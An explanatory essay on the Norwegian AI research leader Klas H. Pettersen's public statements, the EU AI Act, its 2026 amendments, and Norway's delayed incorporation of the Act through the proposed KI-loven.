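# Klas H. Pettersen on responsible AI and the EU AI Act

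## Pettersen's roles and the rules under discussion

Klas H. Pettersen directs SimulaMet, a research institute in Oslo within the Simula group. He trained as a physicist and computational neuroscientist. Until the summer of 2025 he was chief executive of NORA, the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium, through which universities, university colleges and research institutes coordinate their work on AI.

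Pettersen took his master's degree in physics at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in 2000, studying quantum mechanics and relativity theory. He worked briefly in consulting, then completed a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience at the Norwegian University of Life Sciences in 2007. When Simula announced his appointment in April 2025, it said he had spent most of his research career applying physics, mathematics, computer science and AI to the workings of the brain. His research took him to Harvard Medical School and the University of California San Diego, and from 2014 to 2019 he held a research post at the University of Oslo's Faculty of Medicine. He started at SimulaMet on 1 August 2025.

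None of this is legal training. His standing in Norwegian AI policy rests mainly on the NORA post. According to the University of Oslo, his duties there included cooperating with authorities and government funding agencies to develop the field in Norway. Simula also credits him as a key contributor to national AI initiatives, though its praise carries somewhat less weight because it is his new employer.

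### NORA and its mandate

Six universities and Simula announced the NORA consortium on 2 October 2018, according to Simula's *NORA*. A year later it had nine partners, all of which contributed to a common AI strategy, as Simula reported in *NORA's 9 institutions have joined forces on AI with a new strategy*. The University of Bergen, a founding member, later listed eight universities, three university colleges and four research institutes on its *Partners* page. NORA also hosts the Oslo office of CLAIRE, a European network of AI researchers. The office opened in June 2021.

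According to an undated version of NORA's statutes, the consortium exists to strengthen Norwegian research, education and innovation in AI, machine learning and robotics. The statutes also commit it to working within recognised national and international ethical standards and to promoting a sustainable, transparent and inclusive use of AI. They don't define these three adjectives or create a body to apply them, so the clause is a statement of direction. More concretely, NORA is to be a resource for Norwegian authorities on AI questions and to strengthen Norway's research policy and national investment in AI.

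NORA is organized under the University of Oslo, which employs its staff, and is not a separate legal entity. Each partner has one vote at the yearly owners' meeting, which elects a board of seven. The chief executive runs the secretariat under the board's supervision. Companies and public bodies can join as associates, with the right to speak but not vote. NORA's income comes mainly from membership fees.

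Pettersen's calls for more research funding as NORA's chief executive are weak evidence of personal conviction, because anyone in the post would be expected to do much the same under the statutes, and the institutions that stand to gain pay the fees. General praise for transparency is weak evidence for the same reason. His remarks are better evidence of his own views when they go into detail that the mandate does not require, or conflict with what the members would want. NORA's 2021 submission on the draft AI Act is a consortium document, regardless of who wrote it. Since August 2025 he has answered to a different board, but its interests partly overlap with NORA's because Simula helped found NORA.

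### Responsible, trustworthy and explainable

These three words have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. A model that marks suspected tumours on chest scans for a radiologist helps illustrate the differences.

Explainable AI means methods that show people why a system produced a given output. For the scan model, this could be a coloured overlay showing which areas of the image influenced the result. Even an accurate explanation does not make the result right. The overlay might show that the model responds to a label printed in the corner by one hospital's scanner and ignores the lung. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview points out that it is often impossible to find out why a system reached a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether, for example, a job applicant was treated unfairly.

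Trustworthy AI is the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. To meet that definition, the developers of the scan model would need a legal basis for using the patients' images, evidence that the model performs about as well for women as for men, and evidence that it stays accurate on images from a different scanner. Explanations help with some of these checks but not others. Norwegian research policy treats explanations as one part of trustworthy AI. The Research Council of Norway describes a Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI that will study how to make systems more accurate, interpretable, inclusive and fair.

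Responsible AI concerns the people around the model. It means developing and using AI within ethical and legal norms, so that identifiable people answer for its effects. At the hospital, somebody has to decide whether a radiologist also reads the scans the model marks as clean, somebody has to keep count of the tumours it misses, and the patient has to know where to complain. A hospital could buy a thoroughly tested model and still use it irresponsibly by sending patients home based only on its output.

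NORA's statutes contain none of the three terms. "Transparent" comes closest to "explainable", but is broader because it can also cover openness about where and why an institution uses AI.

### How the AI Act sorts AI

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's attempt to turn trustworthiness into legal duties. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that the law classifies AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, under separate rules.

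The strictest rule for AI systems is a ban. The Commission counts nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. Lawmakers added the ninth in 2026 to cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. These are two separate prohibitions in the legal text.

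High-risk systems are the tier below the banned practices, and they are legal under strict requirements. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The second is to be a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. The scan-reading model would normally be high-risk in the second way, as a medical device. Its provider would have to meet requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. In practice, that means recording which images were used in training and giving a radiologist the means to overrule the model.

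Providers can prove compliance most easily by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that carry a legal presumption of conformity. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

The Act also sets lighter duties on transparency. People should know when they are dealing with a chatbot, anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is one, and providers of generative systems must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video. Systems that raise none of these concerns face no specific requirements, and the Commission considers most systems to be in this group.

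Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind OpenAI's and Google's chatbots, have duties regardless of what anyone later builds with those models. The Commission supervises these providers directly. Its draft procedural rules, which Digital Watch summarised in *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, would let it demand access to source code and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

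### The research exemption

For a consortium of universities, the most important provisions in the Act are probably the two research exemptions in Article 2. Article 2(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, exempts systems and models developed specifically for scientific research and development and put into service for that "sole purpose", along with their output. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on any system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service, including commercial product development. According to Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the law should support innovation, respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

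A doctoral student who trains the scan model on archived images to write a paper is outside the Act. So is a start-up that improves the model in order to sell it, as long as the model stays in the laboratory. Once the team tries the model on patients in a working clinic, the Act's provisions on testing in real-world conditions apply, because the exemption does not cover such testing. A hospital that builds the model itself and begins using it for diagnosis has put it into service, even if nobody pays for it.

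Under the same recital, the Act still applies to any AI system not made solely for research, including a commercial system used by a university researcher. Exempt research must also follow recognised ethical and professional standards and other EU law, which for patient images includes data protection law.

The phrase "sole purpose" is difficult to apply because much applied AI research, especially in medicine, aims to produce both a paper and a product. The Commission acknowledged this difficulty in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). It reported that stakeholders needed guidance on both exemptions, including for pre-clinical research and the development of medical devices, and promised to work on that guidance as a priority. It proposed no change to the wording.

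### What the Digital Omnibus changed

That proposal, dated 19 November 2025 and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was mainly about delay. National authorities were not in place and standards were missing, so the Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support tools. Parliament and the member states settled on fixed dates instead. The result, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's briefing gives the adoption date as 29 May, but the Official Journal gives the July date. The regulation amends Article 2 in several places but leaves paragraphs 6 and 8, the research exemption, unchanged.

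| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement starts |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on sexual imagery; marking duty for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
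| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each member state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for trying out new systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

The law firm Paul, Weiss lists medical devices among the products in the last row, so the developer of the scan model has until August 2028. A model already on the market by then is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the extra months for marking synthetic content do not extend to the other transparency duties, which have applied since August 2026.

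How much else changed is debatable. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly gave the EU more time. The Commission's own memorandum partly supports her, since the Commission wrote there that the proposal would change neither the range of regulated systems nor the substantive requirements. The final text went further. It moved machinery largely into its own sectoral law and narrowed the definition of a safety component. It also weakened the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so that organisations deploying AI systems, including universities, must now take measures to support their staff's learning. The most promising change for medical AI is that the Commission can now limit particular requirements where product law already gives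 equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases, and until it does, Raposo's view is hard to refute for a developer of medical AI.

### How an EU regulation reaches Norway

An EU regulation binds member states directly, but it has to pass through several stages before it becomes law in Norway, which is not a member. Norway takes part in the single market through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), alongside Iceland and Liechtenstein.

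The EU institutions usually begin by labelling a text as relevant to the EEA, as they did with the Omnibus. The three countries still assess for themselves whether the act belongs in the agreement. The Nordic research funder NordForsk described this process for the AI Act in *The EU AI Act*, before the European Parliament's final vote in 2024. The three countries also negotiate adaptations, for instance where a regulation gives powers to an EU body that has no authority over them. The EEA Joint Committee, in which the EU and the three countries decide by agreement, then adds the act to the EEA Agreement. If the decision requires new Norwegian legislation, the Storting, Norway's parliament, has to consent.

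Norway must then make the regulation part of its own law as it stands, normally through a statute or government regulation under which the text applies in Norway with the agreed adaptations. The proposed KI-loven would do this for the AI Act. Amendments must also be incorporated, so the Omnibus does not by itself change any Norwegian deadline.

The dates in the table are therefore EU dates. They can still apply to a Norwegian company, because the Act covers anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. An Oslo firm that sells its scan-reading model to German hospitals has to follow the EU timetable for those sales, while its duties towards a hospital in Bergen depend on when and how Norway brings the Act into its own law.

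## What Pettersen has said in his own name

Pettersen's known statements on AI date from 2021 to April 2025. Most are short, such as a few sentences for a partner's website, a summer letter or a set of slides. He made all of them while he led NORA, usually to people NORA wanted to work with, so they mix opinion with promotion.

### Values and bias in algorithms

The earliest statement is about CLAIRE's Oslo office, which NORA hosts. CLAIRE put no name under it, but the portrait next to it has the file name "klas-pettersen", so it is almost certainly his. The date is less certain, and he may have written it as late as 2022. The office opened on 3 June 2021 and the portrait is in a folder from that September, but the surrounding text mentions Nemonoor, a Norwegian hub for digital innovation that won its EU funding only in mid-2022. CLAIRE's shorter description of the office, *Office Oslo*,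 doesn't include the statement.

He was addressing other AI researchers in Europe. He wrote that AI was in its early days and that people could see only the outline of its influence on their lives. Many of the most important algorithms rely on large interdisciplinary collaborations, he wrote, so researchers need good ways to work together. He added that algorithms "may reflect our values and biases" and that "we" should make sure AI benefits society in the best possible ways.

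Pettersen discusses collaboration and bias together but never quite says that collaboration is a remedy for bias. The natural way to connect them is that people from different fields will notice different biases.

*Discriminatory bias*, by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, starts from the sound premise that algorithms can mirror and perpetuate social biases reflected in data. For example, a program trained on a company's past hiring decisions learns which candidates the company used to prefer.

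Collaboration helps most with deciding what counts as bias. NTNU's *Research group for AI, ethics and philosophy* describes a European project on AI in recruitment based on the principles that the definition of fairness depends on context and that understanding the context takes several disciplines. Seminar slides published by the Norwegian Government (2024) list some of the choices involved, such as whether to aim for equal procedures or equal impact.

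Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 30 of the women hold a certificate that the employer asks for. A program that requires the certificate from everyone passes 50 men and 30 women. A program that has to pass equal shares could pass 40 of each, but only by rejecting ten men who hold the certificate and accepting ten women who don't. Better code won't settle which result is fair. Someone who knows the trade might be able to say whether the certificate matters for the job, and a lawyer might be able to say whether the employer may demand it.

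Collaboration is less useful once the group has agreed on a definition. Someone still has to measure how the program treats each group of people, and the government slides call for tools that detect and even out bias. SINTEF also warns that even an algorithm's programmer may not understand its reasoning, which can change as new data comes in. A panel of philosophers and engineers could therefore approve a program that later becomes biased.

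People from different fields also may not understand each other. *Talking About Algorithms* (Geirbo and Røste, 2023) treats "interdisciplinary translation" as a problem in its own right when public agencies automate casework. *Of Course AI Discriminates* is about the same kind of communication gap.

The biggest limitation is that collaboration is voluntary. The University of Copenhagen's *CPH Tech Policy Brief no. 6* discusses two Danish municipalities that used an algorithm to support decisions on placing children. Two of the brief's three authors had helped uncover this potentially harmful use. Such scrutiny depends on access to the system, and an organisation with something to hide has little reason to grant it unless the law requires it to. The AI Act's duties on data governance and documentation apply whether or not a provider wants to cooperate.

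The University of Bergen's *Socially empowered AI research* calls for new algorithms that can represent societal values, and describes regulations that ensure a just distribution of AI's benefits as "equally important". Pettersen's statement includes no similar call for regulation, but it is only a few sentences long, and he was writing for a research network.

Vestlandsforsking (2023) also thanked him and two NORA colleagues for their help with a study of AI and discrimination in the public sector, though it is unclear from the acknowledgement what he advised. The study's reference group included a law professor and staff from Norway's data protection authority and its equality ombud, which is roughly the mix of people his argument calls for.

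### Summer 2022

Pettersen made his broadest claim in an announcement by Norway Summit, a business conference in Stavanger on technology, innovation and the economy: "Artificial intelligence is the most important technology of our time." The announcement gives the date as 8 June without a year. It was almost certainly 2022, because in a July 2022 letter he described joining forces with Norway Summit in Stavanger "this June".

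He gave reasons for the partnership but not for ranking AI above every other technology. He hoped that new projects would emerge when NORA's experts met investors and decision-makers, and thought that the more than 30 start-ups in NORA's innovation network would enjoy the opportunity. The organisers wanted AI discussed in industries that did not yet use it. In that setting, his superlative was a way to draw attention to AI, and it is compatible with almost any view on how strictly governments should regulate the technology.

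The letter gives a better idea of his concerns. It appeared on NORA's website on 5 July, and an anonymous blog reposted it with a link to the site. In *Summer Time and the Living is Easy*, Pettersen (2022) told NORA's community that the field was heading into a warm "AI summer" after earlier winters, then discussed funding. The Wallenberg foundation had just added 725 million Swedish kronor to WASP, Sweden's large AI research programme, bringing its donations to 4.9 billion. Denmark had launched its Pioneer Centre for AI with 352.4 million Danish kroner. He noted that Norway had seen nothing similar.

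Most of what follows is a list of achievements: a national research school, a Norwegian AI cloud, and cooperation with American national laboratories and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. He singled out the journal *Nordic Machine Intelligence* as "really important". The research community owns it, and it charges neither authors nor readers. He was proudest that Norwegian researchers had come together. He wrote that building an AI ecosystem was mostly about "building human relationships".

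Pettersen repeats the CLAIRE argument here but leaves out the bias. He doesn't mention any danger from AI, or the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed more than a year earlier. This was a cheerful holiday message, so the omission means little.

### The Nordic talk of October 2023

On 13 October 2023 Pettersen spoke in Oslo to about 100 people from technology companies, public authorities and research institutions in four Nordic countries. The media company Schibsted and the Confederation of Norwegian Enterprise were among the organisers, according to the University of Oslo's *Recap from Nordic Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. The mathematician Anders Hansen also lectured, on hallucinations and the limits of trustworthy AI, but Pettersen's subject was more general. His slides, *Status of AI in the Nordic Countries* (2023), are mostly headings and quotations, so they show what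 he chose to present but little of how he argued.

He began by comparing the four countries' national strategies and the research bodies behind them.

| Country | Strategy | Priorities | Research body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 2017 | All sectors, with mention of energy, wellbeing and transport | Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence |
| Sweden | 2018 | Education and training, research, innovation and use, infrastructure | WASP |
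| Denmark | 2019 | Healthcare, energy and utilities, agriculture, transport | Pioneer Centre for AI |
| Norway | 2020 | Health, seas and oceans, public administration, energy, mobility | NORA |

Norway was the last to publish a strategy. Its priorities are similar to Denmark's but include the sea instead of farming. Sweden's strategy focuses on the means of developing AI rather than on particular sectors. The comparison has no column for ethics, rights or regulation.

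Pettersen again discussed funding, and put WASP's total at 6 billion Swedish kronor from 2015 to at least 2031, or about 350 million a year. The Danish centre had just over 350 million Danish kroner for 13 years, or about 27 million a year. He gave no sum for Finland or Norway. For Norway he instead showed NORA's members, councils and start-up network, which fits his complaint from the year before.

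The last part of the talk was titled "The Nordic Region in 2030 – which path should we take?" Its opening slide had two items: a Nordic "knowledge center for management of artificial intelligence" and the question of how the region can use AI to become more competitive "without compromising individual rights".

The centre was apparently not his idea. The centrist party group in the Nordic Council, the forum for cooperation between the Nordic parliaments, had proposed one under almost the same name less than six weeks earlier. In *Medlemsförslag om ett nordiskt kunskapscentrum för hanteringen av artificiell intelligens* (Mittengruppen, 2023), the group asked the Nordic governments to bring together academia, business, public authorities and civil society. Expert groups on subjects such as ethics, regulation and security would draft guidelines and policy proposals. The group's chair, Friðriksson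 (2023), presented the plan to the Council on 1 November and described the centre as a place where experts would meet and give advice. Its advice would not have been binding.

A centre eventually opened, with a somewhat different purpose. In August 2024, AI Sweden's *Preparations for Nordic AI Center are underway* (2024) reported that Nordic Innovation, an agency under the Nordic Council of Ministers, had asked AI Sweden, AI Finland and the trade association IKT-Norway to plan a centre for applying and developing AI. New Nordics AI opened in Helsinki on 22 October 2025 with 30 million Danish kroner over three years. Its stated goal is to make the Nordic and Baltic region more competitive by increasing the use of AI there, though it will also support policy development. The party group had already claimed the plan as its own in Mittengruppen's *Centre Group Proposal for an AI Center Becomes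 Reality* (2025). Nordic Innovation's *New Nordic-Baltic AI center launched* traces the centre to expert recommendations on ethical AI from 2024. Neither account mentions Pettersen.

Pettersen comes closest to discussing regulation in his question about competitiveness and rights. In the question, competitiveness is the aim and individual rights limit how the region may pursue it. This suggests that he thinks the two can conflict but does not want to trade rights for growth. The slides don't answer the question, and its wording may not be his own, since the centre on the same slide came from elsewhere.

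Competitiveness and rights are hard to balance when it comes to health data. The University of Oslo's *Draft Conclusions* (2023) from the seminar list access to high-quality health data as one of the Nordic countries' advantages, but health records are also among the most private information a state holds about its citizens. Letting companies train AI on them freely would help the region compete, while asking every patient for consent would protect rights but leave gaps in the data.

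The seminar's conclusions, which came from two other speakers, Bo Lidegaard and Morten Dæhlen, were that the Nordic countries should take joint initiatives on implementing the AI Act and be frontrunners in trustworthy AI. This resolves the conflict only if customers will pay more for AI they can trust. The conclusions aren't evidence of what Pettersen thought.

### LeCun's case for open models

Pettersen devoted his final slides to testimony that Yann LeCun had given to a US Senate hearing on AI and national security on 19 September 2023. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released its Llama 2 language model for download that summer, so he was also defending his employer's strategy. His argument, in the passages Pettersen chose, runs roughly as follows:

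1. AI is as foundational as the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile device.
2. Open-source technology brought rapid progress in systems that people now regard as basic infrastructure, such as the internet and mobile networks.
3. Industry should therefore build on an open base model, which would become a common standard, as the internet did in the mid-1990s.

LeCun saw a role for proprietary models as well as open ones, and said that not every model "can or should be open".

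The analogy alone doesn't support the conclusion. Intel's microprocessors were foundational and proprietary, so a technology doesn't have to be open just because it is foundational. LeCun's argument depends on AI models resembling the internet in particular, and they differ from it in one important respect. A model's weights contain the capability itself, whether for writing software or for finding ways to break into it, while an internet standard specifies how computers exchange data.

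This is the basis of the main objection to open models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone with modest computing power can train the model to stop refusing. Defenders of open models reply that openness lets outside researchers find faults, and that the danger depends on how much a model adds to what criminals can already get elsewhere. That reply is convincing for weak models but much less so for the strongest ones. Yet industry would most want a strong model as its standard. LeCun's caveat allows for exceptions, but in these excerpts he gives no test for identifying them.

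The argument appealed to the audience in Oslo, where participants wanted joint investment in language models for the Nordic languages. A university that can download a base model can train it further on Norwegian text without an American company's permission.

Pettersen may have quoted LeCun to start a discussion, not necessarily because he agreed with him. He put the quotation under a heading about which path to take, with no opposing quotation beside it, and he had praised free access to research in 2022. This suggests some sympathy with LeCun, but a free journal has none of the risks of a powerful model, so Pettersen's support for free research does not show that he supports free access to such models.

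EU lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act at the time. The version they adopted in 2024 favours open source, but less so as the risk increases. Article 2(12) exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's bans or carry transparency duties. Under Article 53(2), developers who publish a general-purpose model's weights and architecture under such a licence do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The documentation exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 arithmetic operations in training. Meta says the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model used 3.8 × 10^25. The Act therefore treats small open base models roughly as LeCun would want, but not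 the most capable models that could become his industry standard.

### Statements from 2025

On 26 February 2025 Pettersen signed an agreement in Stockholm with representatives of the Swedish, Finnish, Danish and Icelandic research centres. Through their partnership, Nordic AIR, the centres are to share experience in basic AI research. In WASP's *National academic AI centers in the Nordics formalize collaboration* (2025), he argued that in "a more polarized and less predictable world" it was important to work with reliable partners who share one's values. He predicted the partnership would give the Nordic countries global influence, with "transparency, a trust-based approach and democratic values at its core".

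Pettersen's reason for wanting collaboration had changed since the CLAIRE statement, in which he called for work across disciplines because of what algorithms need. He now wanted collaboration across borders because of the state of the world, and only with like-minded countries. Transparency in this sentence describes how the partners will behave. It does not require AI systems to explain their output, and it adds little to what his position already required, since NORA's statutes committed him to transparent AI.

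Kristinn Rúnar Þórisson, who directs the Icelandic centre and is quoted in the same announcement, went much further than Pettersen. He said that the Nordic countries should develop their own AI technology, regulation, principles and ethics, and that other countries should not dictate them. Pettersen did not discuss regulation in his short quote, although the announcement had room for views on it.

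When Simula announced his new post that April, he called SimulaMet's research "at the highest international level" and important both nationally and internationally. He has no known statements on the AI Act or explainable AI, and his only known remark on AI's risks, the one about bias, came before he took over at SimulaMet.

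## NORA's submission on the AI Act and the law's route into Norway

In the spring of 2021 the Norwegian government asked for comments at short notice as it prepared a national position on the Commission's proposed AI Act. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Innspill til arbeidet med EUs forslag til KI-forordning* (2021) lists 24 organisations that replied, among them Microsoft's Norwegian arm, three trade unions, the Consumer Council and NORA, which Pettersen led. The list contains only names, so it shows that NORA made a submission but not what NORA argued or who signed it.

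Two other submissions give an idea of what Norwegian researchers and regulators cared about at the time, though neither is a guide to NORA's.

SINTEF (2021) supported the proposal in a short email. It liked the risk-based approach because the draft tied risk to the use of AI rather than to the technology itself. It doubted that a law could be both flexible enough for a technology still under development and predictable enough for investors. It also found it hard to understand how the proposal fitted with the rules for products that other laws already regulated. The Omnibus addressed this overlap five years later.

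SINTEF welcomed regulatory sandboxes and said that a lighter regulatory burden for researchers was key to keeping European AI research at the forefront. It didn't specify which burdens it meant.

The Guild, a network of European research-intensive universities, had the same worry. Aurora Universities (2021), another university network, endorsed The Guild's recommendations that December and warned that the Act might burden research and researchers. The fear was reasonable in 2021 because the Commission's draft had no general research exemption. Lawmakers added one during the negotiations.

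The draft also defined AI partly through a list of techniques in an annex, including statistical methods that many researchers use without thinking of them as AI. The Guild wanted a high-level expert group that included academic researchers to advise on when technical progress called for changes to the annex or the main text. Lawmakers later dropped the list, which removed the need to keep it up to date, and defined an AI system roughly as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

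Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet (2021), was more concerned with enforcement. It argued that each country should make its data protection authority the supervisor for AI, since these authorities already enforced data protection law on AI systems and knew how to assess risks to fundamental rights. Companies would also deal with a single authority. The argument is sensible, but Datatilsynet was proposing itself for the role in Norway. It also wanted the new European AI Board to be more independent of the Commission.

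Its comments on sandboxes are more interesting because it had run one since late 2020, giving free guidance to a handful of organisations at a time. It strongly supported sandboxes but wanted the law to make clear that taking part did not amount to approval and that participants remained accountable. It was also uneasy about a clause letting participants reuse personal data collected for other purposes to develop certain systems in the public interest. Few companies would get a place, so access to the data could become a competitive advantage, and some might join for the data rather than to learn how to build AI responsibly.

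### The Research Council's expert group

Pettersen's name does appear on a policy document. He was one of 13 members of a group that advised Forskningsrådet, the Research Council of Norway, on a five-year research programme known as the AI billion. The group, chaired by Tanja Storsul, delivered Forskningsrådet's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen* on 15 November 2023. The text doesn't identify which members wrote or insisted on which parts. It shows what Pettersen was willing to put his name to, which is weaker evidence of his views than a statement of his own.

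The group called much of today's AI immature and not very transparent. It asked for research to make AI more accurate, better at conveying uncertainty, more responsible, more explainable and more energy-efficient. It wrote that AI used in society must be far more transparent and explainable than it is now. By this it meant that people should know what data and methods a system relies on, what it is good for and what it does badly, as well as the reason for each output.

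The demand about uncertainty is separate and at least as useful in a clinic. Suppose a model gives each of 100 scans a 60 per cent chance of showing a tumour. If about 60 of them do, the radiologist can rely on the figure when deciding whom to examine further, even if the model doesn't explain it. If only 20 do, a persuasive explanation would make the radiologist more likely to trust a wrong figure.

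The group also wrote that AI reproduces the skew in its training data, and that the large models contain little Norwegian data, whether text, images or medical records. It wanted research in the humanities and social sciences so that developers build ethical conditions into the technology from the start. This goes further than Pettersen's own remark about bias, in which he named no particular remedy.

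The group treated regulation mainly as something to study. It listed regulation as a topic under trust in society and counted research on it among Norway's strengths. It also hoped the programme would contribute to "constructive and regulated" use of AI, especially in health and the public sector, so it evidently saw no contradiction between regulation and useful applications. But it didn't say how strict the rules should be or mention the AI Act, although EU negotiators were less than four weeks from a deal.

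### KI-loven and its delays

The Commission had not originally labelled its proposal as relevant to the EEA. The Council of the EU did so in December 2022, and a Norwegian government working group reached the same conclusion in autumn 2023. Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens* reproduces the ministry's December 2024 assessment, which explains why incorporation would not be straightforward. The provisions on police cooperation and border control needed separate treatment because those areas are outside the EEA Agreement. The Commission's sole power to supervise general-purpose models also called for an adaptation. The ministry wanted to move quickly so that Norwegian rules would not diverge from the EU's.

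*Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, 2025) presented the government's plan in March 2025. Karianne Tung, then the minister, said Norway would be "on the same starting line" as the EU, with a law in force from late summer 2026. The Norwegian Communications Authority, Nkom, would coordinate supervision, work with the authorities for each sector and act as the contact point for the EU. Datatilsynet would therefore not get the leading role it had asked for in 2021, though the government expected it to cooperate with Nkom. AI Norway, a new advisory service within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, would run a sandbox.

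The ministry published the draft KI-loven on 30 June 2025 and accepted comments until 30 September, according to *Norway's new AI Act* by the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig. Pettersen left NORA between those dates, so comments from NORA would not be evidence of his view. There are no known comments from Simula or SimulaMet.

Several public bodies were content with the draft's design, a short law that would make the EU text apply in Norway. NIM (2025), the national human rights institution, pointed out that the same method had worked well for data protection. Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet (2025), the labour and welfare directorate, supported the choice of Nkom and liked the power to add detailed regulations as authorities gained experience.

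Opinions differed more on how far Norway should go beyond the EU. The ministry thought that parts of the Act might fall outside the EEA Agreement, which in theory left Norway free to choose its own rules there, but it proposed to follow the Act or be stricter. NIM agreed because it thought people in Norway should have the same protection as others when the police use AI. The technology association TEK Norge wanted Norwegian law to match the Act, with no national additions. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because NIM was thinking of the police, while TEK Norge's members are companies. Parliament could limit police use of AI more strictly without adding duties for start-ups.

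The timetable then slipped. In August 2026 Tung told the news agency NTB that the government would first consult on the EU's amendments and hoped to present a bill in spring 2027. That date depends on negotiations with the EU over the EEA adaptations. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reported the news on the day transparency duties began to apply in the EU but not in Norway. Tung said AI was still regulated by data protection, criminal and copyright law.

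The promised consultation opened on 30 October 2026 under a new minister, Torgeir Micaelsen. Teige (2026) points out in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the consultation changes no existing Norwegian rules. Micaelsen says the amendments will help businesses by simplifying requirements and giving them more opportunities to test products. As of early December 2026, Norway still has no AI law of its own, and the AI Act is not part of Norwegian law.

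For now, Norwegians mainly lack the Act's bans and transparency duties. The Act does not yet require a Norwegian shop to tell its Norwegian customers that they are talking to a chatbot, as it does a Danish competitor. Existing law covers some of the same ground. For example, an employer who wanted to read workers' emotions from video would have to justify it under data protection law. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, so Norway could pass its law in 2027 and still apply them at the same time as everyone else. If it does, Tung's promise would hold for the most demanding part of the Act.

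### Would the rules drive start-ups away?

In 2023, Pettersen asked how the Nordic region could use AI to compete without compromising individual rights. Two years later, Norwegian business groups and the government were arguing about how to use AI to compete.

In Computer Weekly's *EU regulation sharpens fear of Norwegian AI exodus*, from autumn 2025, Ingvild Strand von Krogh of the business association Abelia said that several companies, especially young ones, were looking towards the UK, where they expected lighter regulation and better access to capital. Christopher Hof of TEK Norge compared the Act to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He thought fear of mistakes and huge fines had held back digitalisation in Norway, and that the same could happen with AI. The AI Act's largest fines, which apply only to breaches of its bans on certain AI practices, are 35 million euros or 7 per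 cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither Abelia nor TEK Norge opposed the law. Abelia wanted Norwegian rules as close to the EU's as possible so that its members could sell there. In its consultation reply, TEK Norge asked for written guidance from Nkom within ten days, a right to correct mistakes, sandbox decisions within four weeks, and sanctions only as a last resort. It also wanted authorities to actively use Article 6(3), which exempts a system with a sensitive use from the high-risk group if it poses no significant risk. These demands concern how Nkom would do its work, and all of them could be met without changing the Act.

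Cecilie Myrseth, then minister of trade and industry, said the Act would make it easier for Norwegian companies to compete because they would follow the same rules as the rest of Europe. The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance added that few systems are high-risk, so the Act would not significantly affect the general need for innovation.

The strength of this argument depends on where a company sells. A firm in Trondheim that exports recruitment software to Germany has to meet the EU's requirements whatever the Storting does. A matching Norwegian law costs it little and saves it from keeping two versions of the product. A firm that sells the same software only to Norwegian employers takes on a new expense without gaining a market, unless the law makes customers trust it more. A start-up that wants to try its product at home for a couple of years and export it later is in the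 hardest position, because it would pay for compliance before it had much income. Myrseth's argument doesn't resolve that problem, and the ministry's point about numbers doesn't help if the start-up's product is one of the few.

Moving to Britain would only give a company more time, because British companies that sell to EU customers also have to follow the Act. An unnamed figure with close ties to the Norwegian industry told Computer Weekly that Norway could have given its companies the same extra time by using the slow EEA process to postpone the law for up to two years. The government had no such plan, but the delay has since given companies some of that time. It has also reduced the predictability that SINTEF asked for in 2021, because companies find it harder to know which duties will apply and when.

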